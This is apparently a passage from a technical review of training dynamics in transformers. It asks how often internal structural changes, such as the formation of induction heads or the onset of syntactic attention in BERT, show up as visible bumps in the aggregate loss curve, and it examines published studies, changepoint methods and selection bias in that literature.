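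new key at j = σ(α) × (key at j) + (1 - σ(α)) × (key at j - 1)

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts separately for each head. Each key can now carry information about the preceding token, which normally requires an earlier layer, so a single layer is enough to form induction heads.

If induction heads cause the transition, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through it, and a two-layer model with smeared keys should reach it sooner. Both predictions held. The models were otherwise trained in the same way as the ordinary small models, so neither the schedule nor the order of the data can explain the shift. But smeared keys could also help with other computations that depend on pairs of neighbouring tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the transition needs some mechanism of this kind, and induction heads are one example.

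Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained small models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context gain came from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. The result was less decisive for small models that also had MLP layers, which process each position separately, and they did not run this test on the largest models. A large model may form other multi-layer circuits at the same time as its induction heads, and these could account for part of its bump.

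Removing a head after training shows what the head does, but not whether its formation lowered the loss. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training instead. Their two-layer models were given two labelled images and had to label a third that matched one of them. The loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the models in effect guessed between the two labels, then fell almost to zero as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues repeated the training with only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Every head could learn the task alone, but the loss dropped later than in the full model, and at a different step for each head.

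*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) simplified the problem until 19 numbers described all the weights. Only three of these grew large during training, and together they form an induction head. Training those three alone gave almost the same loss curve as training all 19.

Every example in both of these artificial tasks requires induction, so the affected fraction f in the dilution formula is 1. The tasks show that an induction circuit can cause a sudden drop in loss, but natural text dilutes the effect.

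### Which tokens changed

If induction heads caused a bump, loss should also fall where a token is followed by the same token as last time, and rise where it is followed by a different one. In the Harry Potter passage that Olsson and colleagues examined, most of the changes were at repeated tokens. The last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times, became much easier to predict. Loss rose elsewhere, so the bump shows only the net change.

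One passage is only an illustration, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. They also tracked the losses on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and used principal component analysis to find the two main directions in which these losses varied. Plotted along these directions, the paths of the multi-layer models turned sharply during the transition, but the one-layer model's path did not. If training had only sped up, the models would have moved faster along the same path.

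This check needs only saved checkpoints and a fixed set of texts. A researcher can sort the tokens into three groups: those that repeat what followed the preceding token earlier in the text, those that differ from it, and those whose preceding token has not appeared before. If induction heads explain a bump, the loss should fall in the first group, rise in the second and stay close to its trend in the third. There is no obvious reason for a cut in the learning rate to produce that pattern.

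### Shared data and repeated seeds

Olsson and colleagues gave all the models trained on a given dataset the same text in the same order, so the models' agreement on the timing is weaker evidence than their number suggests. An unusually repetitive stretch of text could have triggered the transition in all of them at once. The one-layer control does not rule this out, because a one-layer model could not have learned induction from that stretch. The smeared-key models count against it, since their transition moved while the data stayed the same. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the transition in the same way.

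Repeating a run with reshuffled data tests this more directly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differ in their starting parameters and the composition of their batches. Across sizes and seeds, the models began to give non-random answers to test questions around step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. No single stretch of text can explain that agreement, because the training sequences were assembled differently for each seed.

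The seeds still share a learning-rate schedule. The rate rises until about step 2,000, so the change at step 1,000 happens during warm-up. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how much the models' internal representations of linguistic information shifted between checkpoints, and found that this roughly followed the learning rate. More seeds with the same schedule would not separate the effect of warm-up from that of a new circuit. They also did not measure induction heads in each run. They connect the change to induction heads because other studies found them forming in Pythia at about that time.

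Repeating a run with different seeds is a better way to identify accidental features of a loss curve. Only two of the 50 runs had loss spikes, both at the largest model size. Someone who had only one of those two runs might have taken its spikes for a normal part of training.

van der Wal and colleagues also fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, to summary statistics of the parameters. The first change of state came at step 2,000 in the 160-million-parameter runs, with no variation between seeds. In the 70-million-parameter runs it came at about step 6,000, give or take 600. van der Wal and colleagues warn that early changes of state may be too consistent to reveal a link with circuits. If two events happen at the same step in every run, their timing cannot show whether one depends on the other.

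### Hoogland and colleagues: two stages in one transition

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for changepoints in a different series, the local learning coefficient. This measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters near a given point. Around a minimum, consider the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as

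ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in each of d directions, λ is d/2. A direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing, and one in which the loss rises with the fourth power adds a quarter. A higher coefficient therefore means, loosely, that more of the parameters matter.

To estimate it, Hoogland and colleagues let the parameters wander randomly near a checkpoint, with a pull back towards it, and recorded the average loss. The estimate is

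λ̂ = nβ × (average loss nearby - loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ is a constant, set to 21.7 for the language models. They then smoothed the estimates over training and calculated the slope against the logarithm of the step number. A stage ends at a plateau, where the slope is zero or comes very close to it.

They applied the method to two small transformers. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context. It saw input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. Its loss is squared error, so it is not measured in nats.

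| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | -2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | -1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common short sequences and uses position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | -0.18 | -1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | -0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
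| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | -0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | -0.32 | +21.4 | Ignores the examples and predicts about zero |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | -2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | -0.07 | -12.3 | Many normalisation weights shrink to zero; accuracy falls on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | -0.05 | -44.1 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
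| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | -0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

Here the induction circuit forms over two stages, whereas Olsson and colleagues treat it as forming in one transition. The two first-layer heads that join the circuit attend increasingly to the previous token through both stages. The prefix-matching score of the second-layer heads rises only in the later stage. The loss falls in both stages, but the coefficient falls slightly in the earlier stage and rises in the later one. Hoogland and colleagues cannot yet explain why the coefficient falls.

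The falls of 0.18 and 0.40 nats include the ordinary progress of training, so they are not bump heights either. The average slope shrinks from stage to stage, at about (22, 9, 5 and 1) × 10^-5 nats per step in language stages 2 to 5, so the stage averages show no acceleration when loss is plotted against step number. Against the natural logarithm of the step number, the loss falls by about 0.62 nats per unit in stage 2, 0.67 in stage 3 and 0.58 in stage 4. The rise from stage 2 to stage 3 could be a faint bump, but rounding in the published figures could account for nearly all of it. A narrow bump within one stage would not show in these averages.

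Hoogland and colleagues observe that two of the regression model's stage boundaries are clearly visible in the loss, unlike those of the language model. They mark the start and end of regression stage 2, when the model learns to use its examples. The boundary between stages 3 and 4 is not clearly visible, although the coefficient fell by 56 over those two stages.

It is also hard to give the induction circuit in the language model a single date. The heads that later make up the circuit begin to read from one another around step 900, near the start of stage 2, but neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs show any induction yet. Previous-token heads start to form at about step 6,500, and induction heads after step 8,500. An alarm at step 7,000 could count as early, late or on time, depending on which measurement defines the change.

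The stages themselves come from a changepoint method. Hoogland and colleagues say that the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice of a linear or logarithmic time axis, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. The theory behind the coefficient also applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training has usually not reached. Two results support the stages. The first four language stages appeared in all five runs, which had different seeds and batch orders, and separate measurements of the heads changed at similar times. However, the last stage split in two in three of the five runs.

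### Testing at a predicted step

A researcher who can predict where a bump should be does not need the strict threshold of a full search. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give an equation for the step U at which induction heads emerge:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Multiplying U by B × C gives the number of training tokens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the constants to runs with many batch and context sizes and to published Pythia checkpoints. To find the emergence step, they fitted straight segments to the prefix-matching score and took the first break. They did not use the loss, so the prediction is independent of any bump. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, over batches of about 500 tokens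 to 2 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and three seeds for each of six configurations gave similar results.

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the equation gives a formation step of about 390. The heads formed somewhat later. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) found that the highest induction score was 0.019 at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and 0.93 at the next checkpoint, near step 1,000. A high correlation over such a wide range of batch sizes still allows errors of this size. A test at exactly step 390 would have missed the change, so a researcher should test a window around the predicted step.

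If a test searches only the window from step 200 to step 1,200 of Pythia's 143,000 steps, and divides a 5 per cent false-alarm rate equally among the steps it searches, its threshold is about 4.1 standard errors, compared with about 5.1 for the whole run. The test then needs about a third less data to detect the same jump.

The equation is more useful for predicting how a bump should move. If a researcher quadruples the batch size and keeps the schedule fixed in steps, induction heads should emerge at about 60 per cent of the original step number, whereas a bump caused by the end of warm-up would stay at the same step.

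Aoyama and colleagues also found that induction heads did not form at all under some conditions, such as contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or training text in which only 30 per cent of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. Runs under these conditions could serve as controls that, unlike the one-layer model, have the same number of layers as the run being tested.

The equation can fail badly outside the conditions it was fitted to. The small models of Olsson and colleagues used about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, a context four times as long as the longest in the main experiment. The equation predicts a transition near step 360, but the observed window opens at about step 2,400. The models' long warm-up may be part of the reason, because the equation has no term for the learning rate, which had reached only about a quarter of its peak at step 360.

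The effect of context length also depends on the task. In the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length, whereas in the equation it shrinks as the context gets longer. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in natural text it also supplies more tokens per step and more repeated pairs. For a new kind of data, refitting the constants on small runs first would be safer.

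### How much warning the loss gives

Timing is only informative if it varies between runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language in which earlier sequences recur at varying distances. Another 15 runs could not develop induction, ten because their training data had no repetition and five because they had only one layer. A run counted as having acquired induction when its advantage on repeated random sequences reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. All 30 ordinary runs acquired it between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

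Howe then compared two alarms. One goes off when the training loss falls below 2.077, and the other when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token reaches 0.10.

| Alarm | Rank correlation with emergence time | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 |
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 |

The loss therefore ranks the runs by emergence time as well as the precursor head does, but it gives almost no warning. Its 50 steps of warning are less than 1 per cent of the time to emergence, and in the worst case the alarm came 25 steps late. Fifty steps might be enough to save an extra checkpoint, but the transition is already under way by then.

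The setting also favoured the loss. Howe chose the loss threshold by trying many values against the known emergence times and keeping the best. All 30 runs used the same language and settings, so their losses were directly comparable. The language was also highly repetitive, so learning to copy affected the aggregate loss much more than it would in ordinary text. A threshold of 2.077 would be meaningless on a different dataset, or even with a different vocabulary. A changepoint detector applied to residuals would not depend on the absolute level of the loss, but Howe's comparison does not show how well one would work.

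The precursor head raised no false alarms in the 15 runs without induction, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18 per cent. In a second artificial language, Howe made attention to the previous token useful for another purpose, and the same alarm went off in all 10 runs where induction could not form. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. In that language, the combined alarm ranked ten new runs perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

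The interval did not stay at 975 steps when the settings changed. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Over 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84 per cent of the time to emergence. Howe noticed this pattern after seeing the data, then set a range in advance and tested it on five new runs at another learning rate. Emergence fell within the range in all five.

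### Larger and more recent models

Evidence on the bump in large, recent models is indirect. Howe examined public checkpoints from OLMo and OLMo-2, two families of open models, but measured heads and copying ability, not the shape of the loss curve. In OLMo, a previous-token head, the precursor to an induction head, had formed by 8 billion tokens, when the copying advantage was only 0.71 nats. The advantage passed 2 nats by 12 billion tokens. In OLMo-2, the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had a previous-token head but no copying advantage, and the next one examined, at 21 billion, had both. Aoyama and colleagues had expected OLMo's first public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, to be past the transition. Induction heads evidently still form in these models, but their timing is hard to predict from older models.

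Large batches may also put the transition inside warm-up. For batches of 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens (about 4 million tokens per step), the equation from Aoyama and colleagues puts the transition at roughly step 210. That is probably too early, given the equation's errors elsewhere, but even a transition five times later would fall within a 2,000-step warm-up. The rising learning rate could then cause a bump by itself. On a plot with a linear token axis, the first 10 billion tokens of a 10-trillion-token run also take up only a thousandth of the width.

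A smooth-looking curve from such a run is therefore weak evidence that there was no bump, and a bump during warm-up is weak evidence of induction heads. Training a small model twice, with warm-ups of different lengths, would show whether the bump follows the learning rate or the prefix-matching score. Changing the warm-up may also shift the score, so the test is whether the bump coincides with the rise in the score in both runs.

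## How often internal change shows in the loss

Induction heads produce a bump in the loss when they form, but this one example is not enough to tell how often internal changes are visible there. Barez and colleagues judge that most transitions are too small to see in the aggregate loss, but no published study appears to have measured the visible share across a range of changes in a language model.

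### What a visibility rate requires

The rate is the fraction of known structural changes that a detector finds in the aggregate loss of the same runs. Researchers identify these changes without looking at the loss and fix the detector's threshold in advance. If they use the loss to help choose the changes, the list will contain too many visible ones. If they adjust the detector after learning when the changes occurred, they can make almost any change look visible.

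The study also needs a rule for matching alarms to internal changes. Suppose the detector raises three alarms in a run, and an alarm matches any change within 5 per cent of the run's length on either side of it. Up to 30 per cent of randomly timed changes would then match an alarm by chance. Some changes also show in the loss only after a delay. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance improved. A wider matching window would catch such cases but would also produce more chance matches.

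Kakati's test of image encoders comes close to having both known internal changes and a detection rule fixed in advance. Its best loss-based detector caught 4 of 26 declines (15 per cent) in time. Howe used the known dates of induction to set the threshold for the loss alarm, so the rule was not fixed in advance. Each study covers a single kind of change in small models, so averaging their results would not give a general rate.

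Other studies only list the internal changes. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) classified every attention head in three models, each with about a billion active parameters, at around ten checkpoints per model. A head's class depends on how much more it attends to a particular position, such as the previous token, than to the rest. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token, whatever that token is, rose from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints. In Pythia 1B the share rose gradually. But the two OLMo checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so the rise in OLMo could also have been gradual.

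Xu also found that, of the heads in the induction circuit either when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times. Counting each head that joins or leaves as a separate change would give a much longer list of changes than counting the circuit once, and probably a much lower share that are visible in the loss.

A loose rule for detecting internal transitions can count ordinary drift as a transition. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, fine-tuned image classifiers for 50 epochs and measured every five epochs how well their internal features separated the classes. A transition was any change in this measure of more than 5 per cent of its starting value in any of four blocks of layers. The largest network averaged 8.7 transitions per run on one dataset, out of a possible ten or so.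 Since almost every interval counted as a transition, the rule could not distinguish sudden reorganisation from steady change.

Some changes also last too long to be assigned to a single point in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) identifies transitions from grammar tests and from the similarity of a model's activations at different checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the paper places one transition between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, a thirtyfold range.

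### Syntax in masked language models

Besides induction heads, the clearest case of an internal change that shows in the loss comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, in which Chen and colleagues studied how masked language models acquire syntax. They trained BERT, a 12-layer masked language model, with three random seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps.

They measured internal change by how well attention followed grammar. In "the dog chased a cat", for example, "cat" depends on "chased". For each type of grammatical relation, they took the attention head that best identified it and checked how often that head linked a word most strongly to its grammatical partner. They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests of 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score.

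The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in all three runs. The attention score rose sharply at the start of the drop and then levelled off, and the grammar score began its own sharp rise later in the same drop. The learning rate had finished warming up at step 10,000 and was declining steadily, so the schedule does not obviously explain these changes. The rise in attention was still abrupt when Chen and colleagues measured it by the average attention weight on the correct word, which has no cut-off between right and wrong. In calculating how often internal changes show in the loss, this drop could be counted as one visible change or two.

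To test whether the attention pattern mattered, the researchers added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives the prediction loss and the grammar score (guessing would score 0.50).

| Attention to grammatical partners | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar score | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
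| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Rewarding the pattern raised the loss even more than penalising it, so a higher loss after the intervention is weak evidence that the model needed the pattern. The grammar scores are better evidence, because they fell only when the penalty lasted throughout training. Timing also links the pattern to the loss. After a brief early penalty, the attention score rose sooner and the loss dropped sooner too, while after a long penalty the attention score never rose sharply.

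The run with the permanent penalty also had a break in its loss, at about step 6,000, although the attention pattern did not form. Chen and colleagues attribute this break to a competing strategy that relies more on distant context. The two loss curves alone do not show which break involved syntax.

After step 6,000, the loss in that run fell smoothly while the model's ability to predict a word from a short passage improved in jumps, first for longer passages and then for shorter ones. The study may therefore include hidden transitions as well as the visible one. In the ordinary run the jumps appeared to coincide, but the checkpoints were further apart at that stage, so the jumps may also have come in sequence.

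Chen and colleagues did not test the loss drop for significance, and they acknowledge that different training settings might remove abrupt changes like this one. But a drop that recurs across three seeds and moves with the attention pattern is unlikely to be noise.

### Splitting the loss by token and direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for transitions in stretches where the aggregate loss is smooth. They tracked each token's loss separately. Because several skills can help predict one token, they also split that loss by the direction in which the parameters moved.

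Let b be a direction in parameter space, ∇L(x) the gradient of token x's loss, and Δθ the movement of the parameters between two checkpoints. The method credits direction b with a change in x's loss of about

(b·∇L(x)) × (b·Δθ) + a curvature correction

If the loss on a token rises by 2 nats per unit of movement along b, and the parameters move 0.01 units the other way, the first term is -0.02 nats. Adding up these changes over training gives a "projected loss" curve for each token and direction. The projected losses account for the whole change in loss only if the chosen directions contain nearly all the movement that affects the loss.

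At each of a series of checkpoints, they chose the direction along which the loss curved most sharply, excluding the part already covered by earlier directions. They dropped directions along which the average projected loss rose over training. For each remaining direction, they clustered tokens by the shape of their projected loss curves.

The first model had 9 million parameters and learned to add three-digit numbers, which requires carrying a 1 into the next column. Clustering the ordinary token losses produced groups that matched the position of the digit in the answer but did not isolate carrying. In the best group, 51 per cent of tokens involved a carry, which is close to chance because random numbers produce a carry into about 47 per cent of tens and hundreds digits. When the projected losses were clustered instead, 97 per cent of tokens in the best group involved a carry.

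The second model had 40 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one group that fit a simple grammatical label. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Along the same direction, the loss on similar phrases with a different grammatical role moved the opposite way, an example of cancellation. Apart from changes very early in training, groups based on the ordinary token losses showed no breaks.

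### What the figure of 0.355 measures

For the addition model, Kangaslahti and colleagues also report how many groups had a "hidden breakthrough". They found the sharpest bend in each token's curve with the largest-second-difference rule, using a distance of 100 steps. A group counted if its bends came, on average, after step 1,000, when the aggregate loss had levelled off. They don't report this figure for the Wikipedia model.

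| Curves used to group the tokens | Share of groups with a late break |
|---|---|
| Ordinary token loss | 0 |
| Step-to-step change in token loss | 0 |
| Loss change allocated to individual weights | 0.019 |
| Projected loss, random directions | 0.031 |
| Squared gradient along the chosen directions | 0.284 |
| Projected loss, directions found with checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.304 |
| Projected loss without the curvature correction | 0.307 |
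| Projected loss, full method | 0.355 |

The 0.355 is a share of groups, and one change in the network can produce several groups because the method clusters the tokens separately for each direction. The zero for ordinary token loss comes from a single clustering, so it is probably based on far fewer groups. Nobody ran a changepoint test on the aggregate loss after step 1,000, so the late breaks may still be visible there.

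The rule for dating breaks is also imprecise. It returns a date for every curve, and it dates a drop by where the fall slows, so a drop that started before step 1,000 can receive a later date. Averaging the dates can also make a group's break look late when most of its tokens broke early. If 85 per cent of the tokens are dated to step 500 and the rest to step 5,000, the average is 1,175, and the whole group counts as having a late break.

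The result depends most on the chosen directions. The method added a new direction every 200 steps over 10,000 steps, so about nine tenths of the directions came from checkpoints after step 1,000, which may favour late breaks. Kangaslahti and colleagues attribute most of the high share to how they chose the directions. Random directions produced a group that was 90 per cent carries but produced very few late breaks. The method can therefore separate the carrying skill from other skills without showing that it arrived late.

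A break along one direction can also appear where no new mechanism exists. Take a model with only two weights, u and v, and the loss u²/2 + v²/20. Start at u = 1 and v = -5, and train by gradient flow. The two weights shrink smoothly towards zero, and the loss at time t is

0.5 e^(-2t) + 1.25 e^(-0.2t)

which is convex throughout. Along the direction that weights u and v equally, however, the projected loss falls at a rate of

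½ (e^(-t) - 0.5 e^(-0.1t))²

This rate starts at 0.125, reaches zero at about t = 0.8, and rises to 0.052 at about t = 3.3. The projected loss therefore stops falling and then drops again, although the model has no circuits and its weights never change course. Splitting the loss into its parts along u and v would show two smooth declines.

A break along one chosen direction therefore does not by itself establish a structural change. The directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues used are less arbitrary than the one in this example, and the purity of the carry group suggests that the movement was related to carrying. The evidence would be stronger if undoing the movement along that direction made the trained network fail at additions that require carrying but not at others.

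### Word formation in a character-level model

Hong and Hong (2025) also claim to have found hidden change, in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, using five seeds and 600 steps. At each checkpoint they had the model generate 30,000 characters, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

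Between about steps 230 and 250, several statistics of the generated text changed together. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Hong and Hong report that the training and validation losses showed no visible transition, but they did not run a changepoint test on either.

Their main statistic is the variance of the number of correct words in windows of 21 words, divided by the mean. It fell from near 1 to below 1, while the same ratio for incorrect words rose from below 1 to near 1. They interpret this as a switch from random to orderly word use. But if each word is independently correct with probability p, the ratio is 1 - p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. A gradual rise in p would produce both changes without any new order, so the two ratios are not independent evidence. The cusps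 they found in these statistics would still need an explanation, such as a temporary fall in p.

The way Hong and Hong generated text may also have exaggerated the abruptness. They mostly took the most probable character at each position. When the probability of one character rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and its only rival falls by the same amount, the output switches to a different character while the loss barely moves. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they studied one model and one text, and did not connect these statistics to changes inside the network. Their result is evidence of a change in behaviour, but the structural change behind it has yet to be found.

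*Feature Lottery?* (2026) directly compares the training loss with a signal computed from an image encoder's internal states. Training continued from one checkpoint either normally or with very small batches. After 25 batches, the training losses were 6.809 and 6.869, a gap within the batch noise, while the signal differed by 0.50 on a logarithmic scale. That difference could also be noise, because each condition had only one run and the signal swung by about 2 in either direction in another of the paper's experiments.

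### Changepoint tests on grammar

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a version of OPT, a language model from Meta, on 100 million words. At each saved checkpoint, they measured the gap between the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each of the 67 BLiMP tests. They then looked for a changepoint in each test's gap rather than in the aggregate loss.

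The first method, an offline relative of CUSUM, compared the average gap before and after each checkpoint and picked the checkpoint where the difference was largest. The second used *ruptures*, a software library that includes PELT and binary segmentation, to look for changes in the distribution of the gap.

The two methods often disagreed widely. For one test of questions, CUSUM put the change at step 350 and *ruptures* put it at step 9,750. For a test of determiner-noun agreement, CUSUM put it at step 20,000 and *ruptures* at step 6,850. About a quarter of all CUSUM changepoints were at step 350, and slightly more than a quarter were at step 20,000 or later. All the *ruptures* changepoints were between steps 3,450 and 9,750.

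Part of the disagreement probably arises because the CUSUM statistic does not adjust for the greater noise in an average of few values. In a series of 20 checkpoints, the difference between the averages before and after a split is about 1.7 times as noisy when one side has two checkpoints as when each side has ten, so noise tends to push the maximum towards the ends. For *ruptures*, Manna and colleagues trimmed both ends of the series, which rules out very early and very late dates. The CUSUM rule also has no threshold.

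Manna and colleagues conclude that a critical phase of grammar learning ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000. Only two of the individual CUSUM dates fall in that range. The averages come close to it because they combine very early dates with very late ones.

The study shows that a language model can settle on a wrong preference even as it improves. In 24 of the 67 tests, the model on average favoured the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. But a shift in a perplexity gap is a change in behaviour, and Manna and colleagues did not compare the dates of these shifts with breaks in the aggregate loss. Without further measurements, the dates cannot supply the numerator or the denominator of a visibility rate.

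### Many small transitions or diffuse learning

Researchers disagree about what usually happens inside a network while its loss curve is smooth. Some think networks learn mostly through discrete transitions, which averaging hides because they are small, numerous and spread over time. Kangaslahti and colleagues favour this view, and theory shows that many such transitions can add up to a smooth curve. Others think most learning is diffuse, with many components improving slightly at the same time, and that the abrupt formation of induction heads is an exception.

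Diffuse learning can still produce sudden results. If a skill's strength is the product of the strengths of its three components, it is at 12.5 per cent of full strength when each component is at 50 per cent, and at 73 per cent when each is at 90 per cent. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed behaviour like that of induction heads. The heads' contributions were mostly additive, and only their combined effect looked sharp.

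The choice of measurement can also make performance appear to jump while the loss changes little. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the network gets each token right independently with probability p. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 11 to 60 per cent, while the loss per token falls by only 0.17 nats. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measurement explains some reported jumps but not all, because others also appear in continuous measurements.

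The two readings lead to different predictions. If transitions are discrete, splitting the loss into better-chosen groups of tokens should give steeper drops. A drop should appear at the same point in training when measured in other ways, and removing one component should undo most of the gain. If learning is diffuse, the loss on smaller groups should fall about as gradually as the average, with more noise. The timing of apparent breaks should depend on the measurement, and removing any single component should do little damage.

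The evidence is mixed. The attention pattern in BERT rose abruptly under two measurements, and the drop in loss moved with it. The late breaks in the addition model nearly disappeared with random directions, which fits diffuse learning but could also mean that random directions blur real transitions. The gradual growth of first-token attention in Pythia 1B fits diffuse learning better, and the jump in OLMo 1B is uncertain because the checkpoints are far apart. Both kinds of learning probably occur, but nobody has measured in what proportions.

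Selecting tokens by how much their loss fell can create a false break in their average loss curve. Suppose token losses change between two checkpoints only by random noise with standard deviation σ. The 1 per cent of tokens with the largest falls will have an average fall of about 2.7σ, which looks like a shared transition. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the tokens in one run and measuring their loss curves in another run with a different seed.

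A visibility rate, meaning the share of internal changes that show in the loss, may not make sense if most learning is diffuse. No list of separate changes could cover diffuse learning, so the rate would describe only the minority of changes that happen at an identifiable point in training.

### The published cases

The table brings together the main cases. Its last column refers to tests on the aggregate loss.

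| Change | Independent evidence | Size in the loss | Formal test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in small transformers (Olsson and colleagues) | Prefix-matching score, altered architecture, removal of heads | Visible bump | No |
| Induction in an artificial language (Howe) | Copying advantage on repeated random sequences | Large enough for a loss level to track it | Fixed level, chosen using the known dates |
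| Previous-token and induction heads (Hoogland and colleagues) | Attention scores, local learning coefficient | Falls of 0.18 and 0.40 nats, including ordinary progress | No |
| Syntactic attention in BERT (Chen and colleagues) | Attention score, penalty during training | Steep drop over about 10,000 steps | No |
| Decline of image features (Kakati) | Linear predictors of known values | Loss kept trending downward | Yes, 4 of 26 timely at best |
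| Carrying in addition (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | Groups of tokens along chosen directions | Aggregate loss flat after step 1,000 | No |
| Word formation (Hong and Hong) | Statistics of generated text | Nothing visible by eye | No |
| Grammar preferences (Manna and colleagues) | Perplexity gaps on sentence pairs | Not measured | Only on the gaps |
| Layer-by-layer readability in Pythia-410M (Rahbar) | Classifiers trained on each layer | Not measured | Only on the internal measurement |

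Counting the visible rows would not give a meaningful rate, because researchers did not choose these cases at random. Bumps draw attention, so researchers looked first for the mechanisms behind them. Suppose training runs contain 1,000 structural changes, of which 20 are visible. If researchers study all 20 but find only 5 per cent of the other 980, the literature will contain 69 changes, and 29 per cent of them will be visible, compared with a true share of 2 per cent.

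Selection can also work in the other direction. Kangaslahti et al. and Hong and Hong looked specifically for changes that are hidden in the loss, and their methods find candidates more easily than they confirm them. If some of those candidates are not structural changes, counting them would make the loss look less informative than it is.

A better estimate would need many internal changes, tracked with a fixed set of measurements at closely spaced checkpoints in several runs, and a loss detector calibrated on control runs. If the detector found 5 of 50 independent changes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share visible in the loss would run from about 3 to 22 per cent. If the same changes recurred in every run, there would be fewer than 50 independent cases and the interval would be wider.
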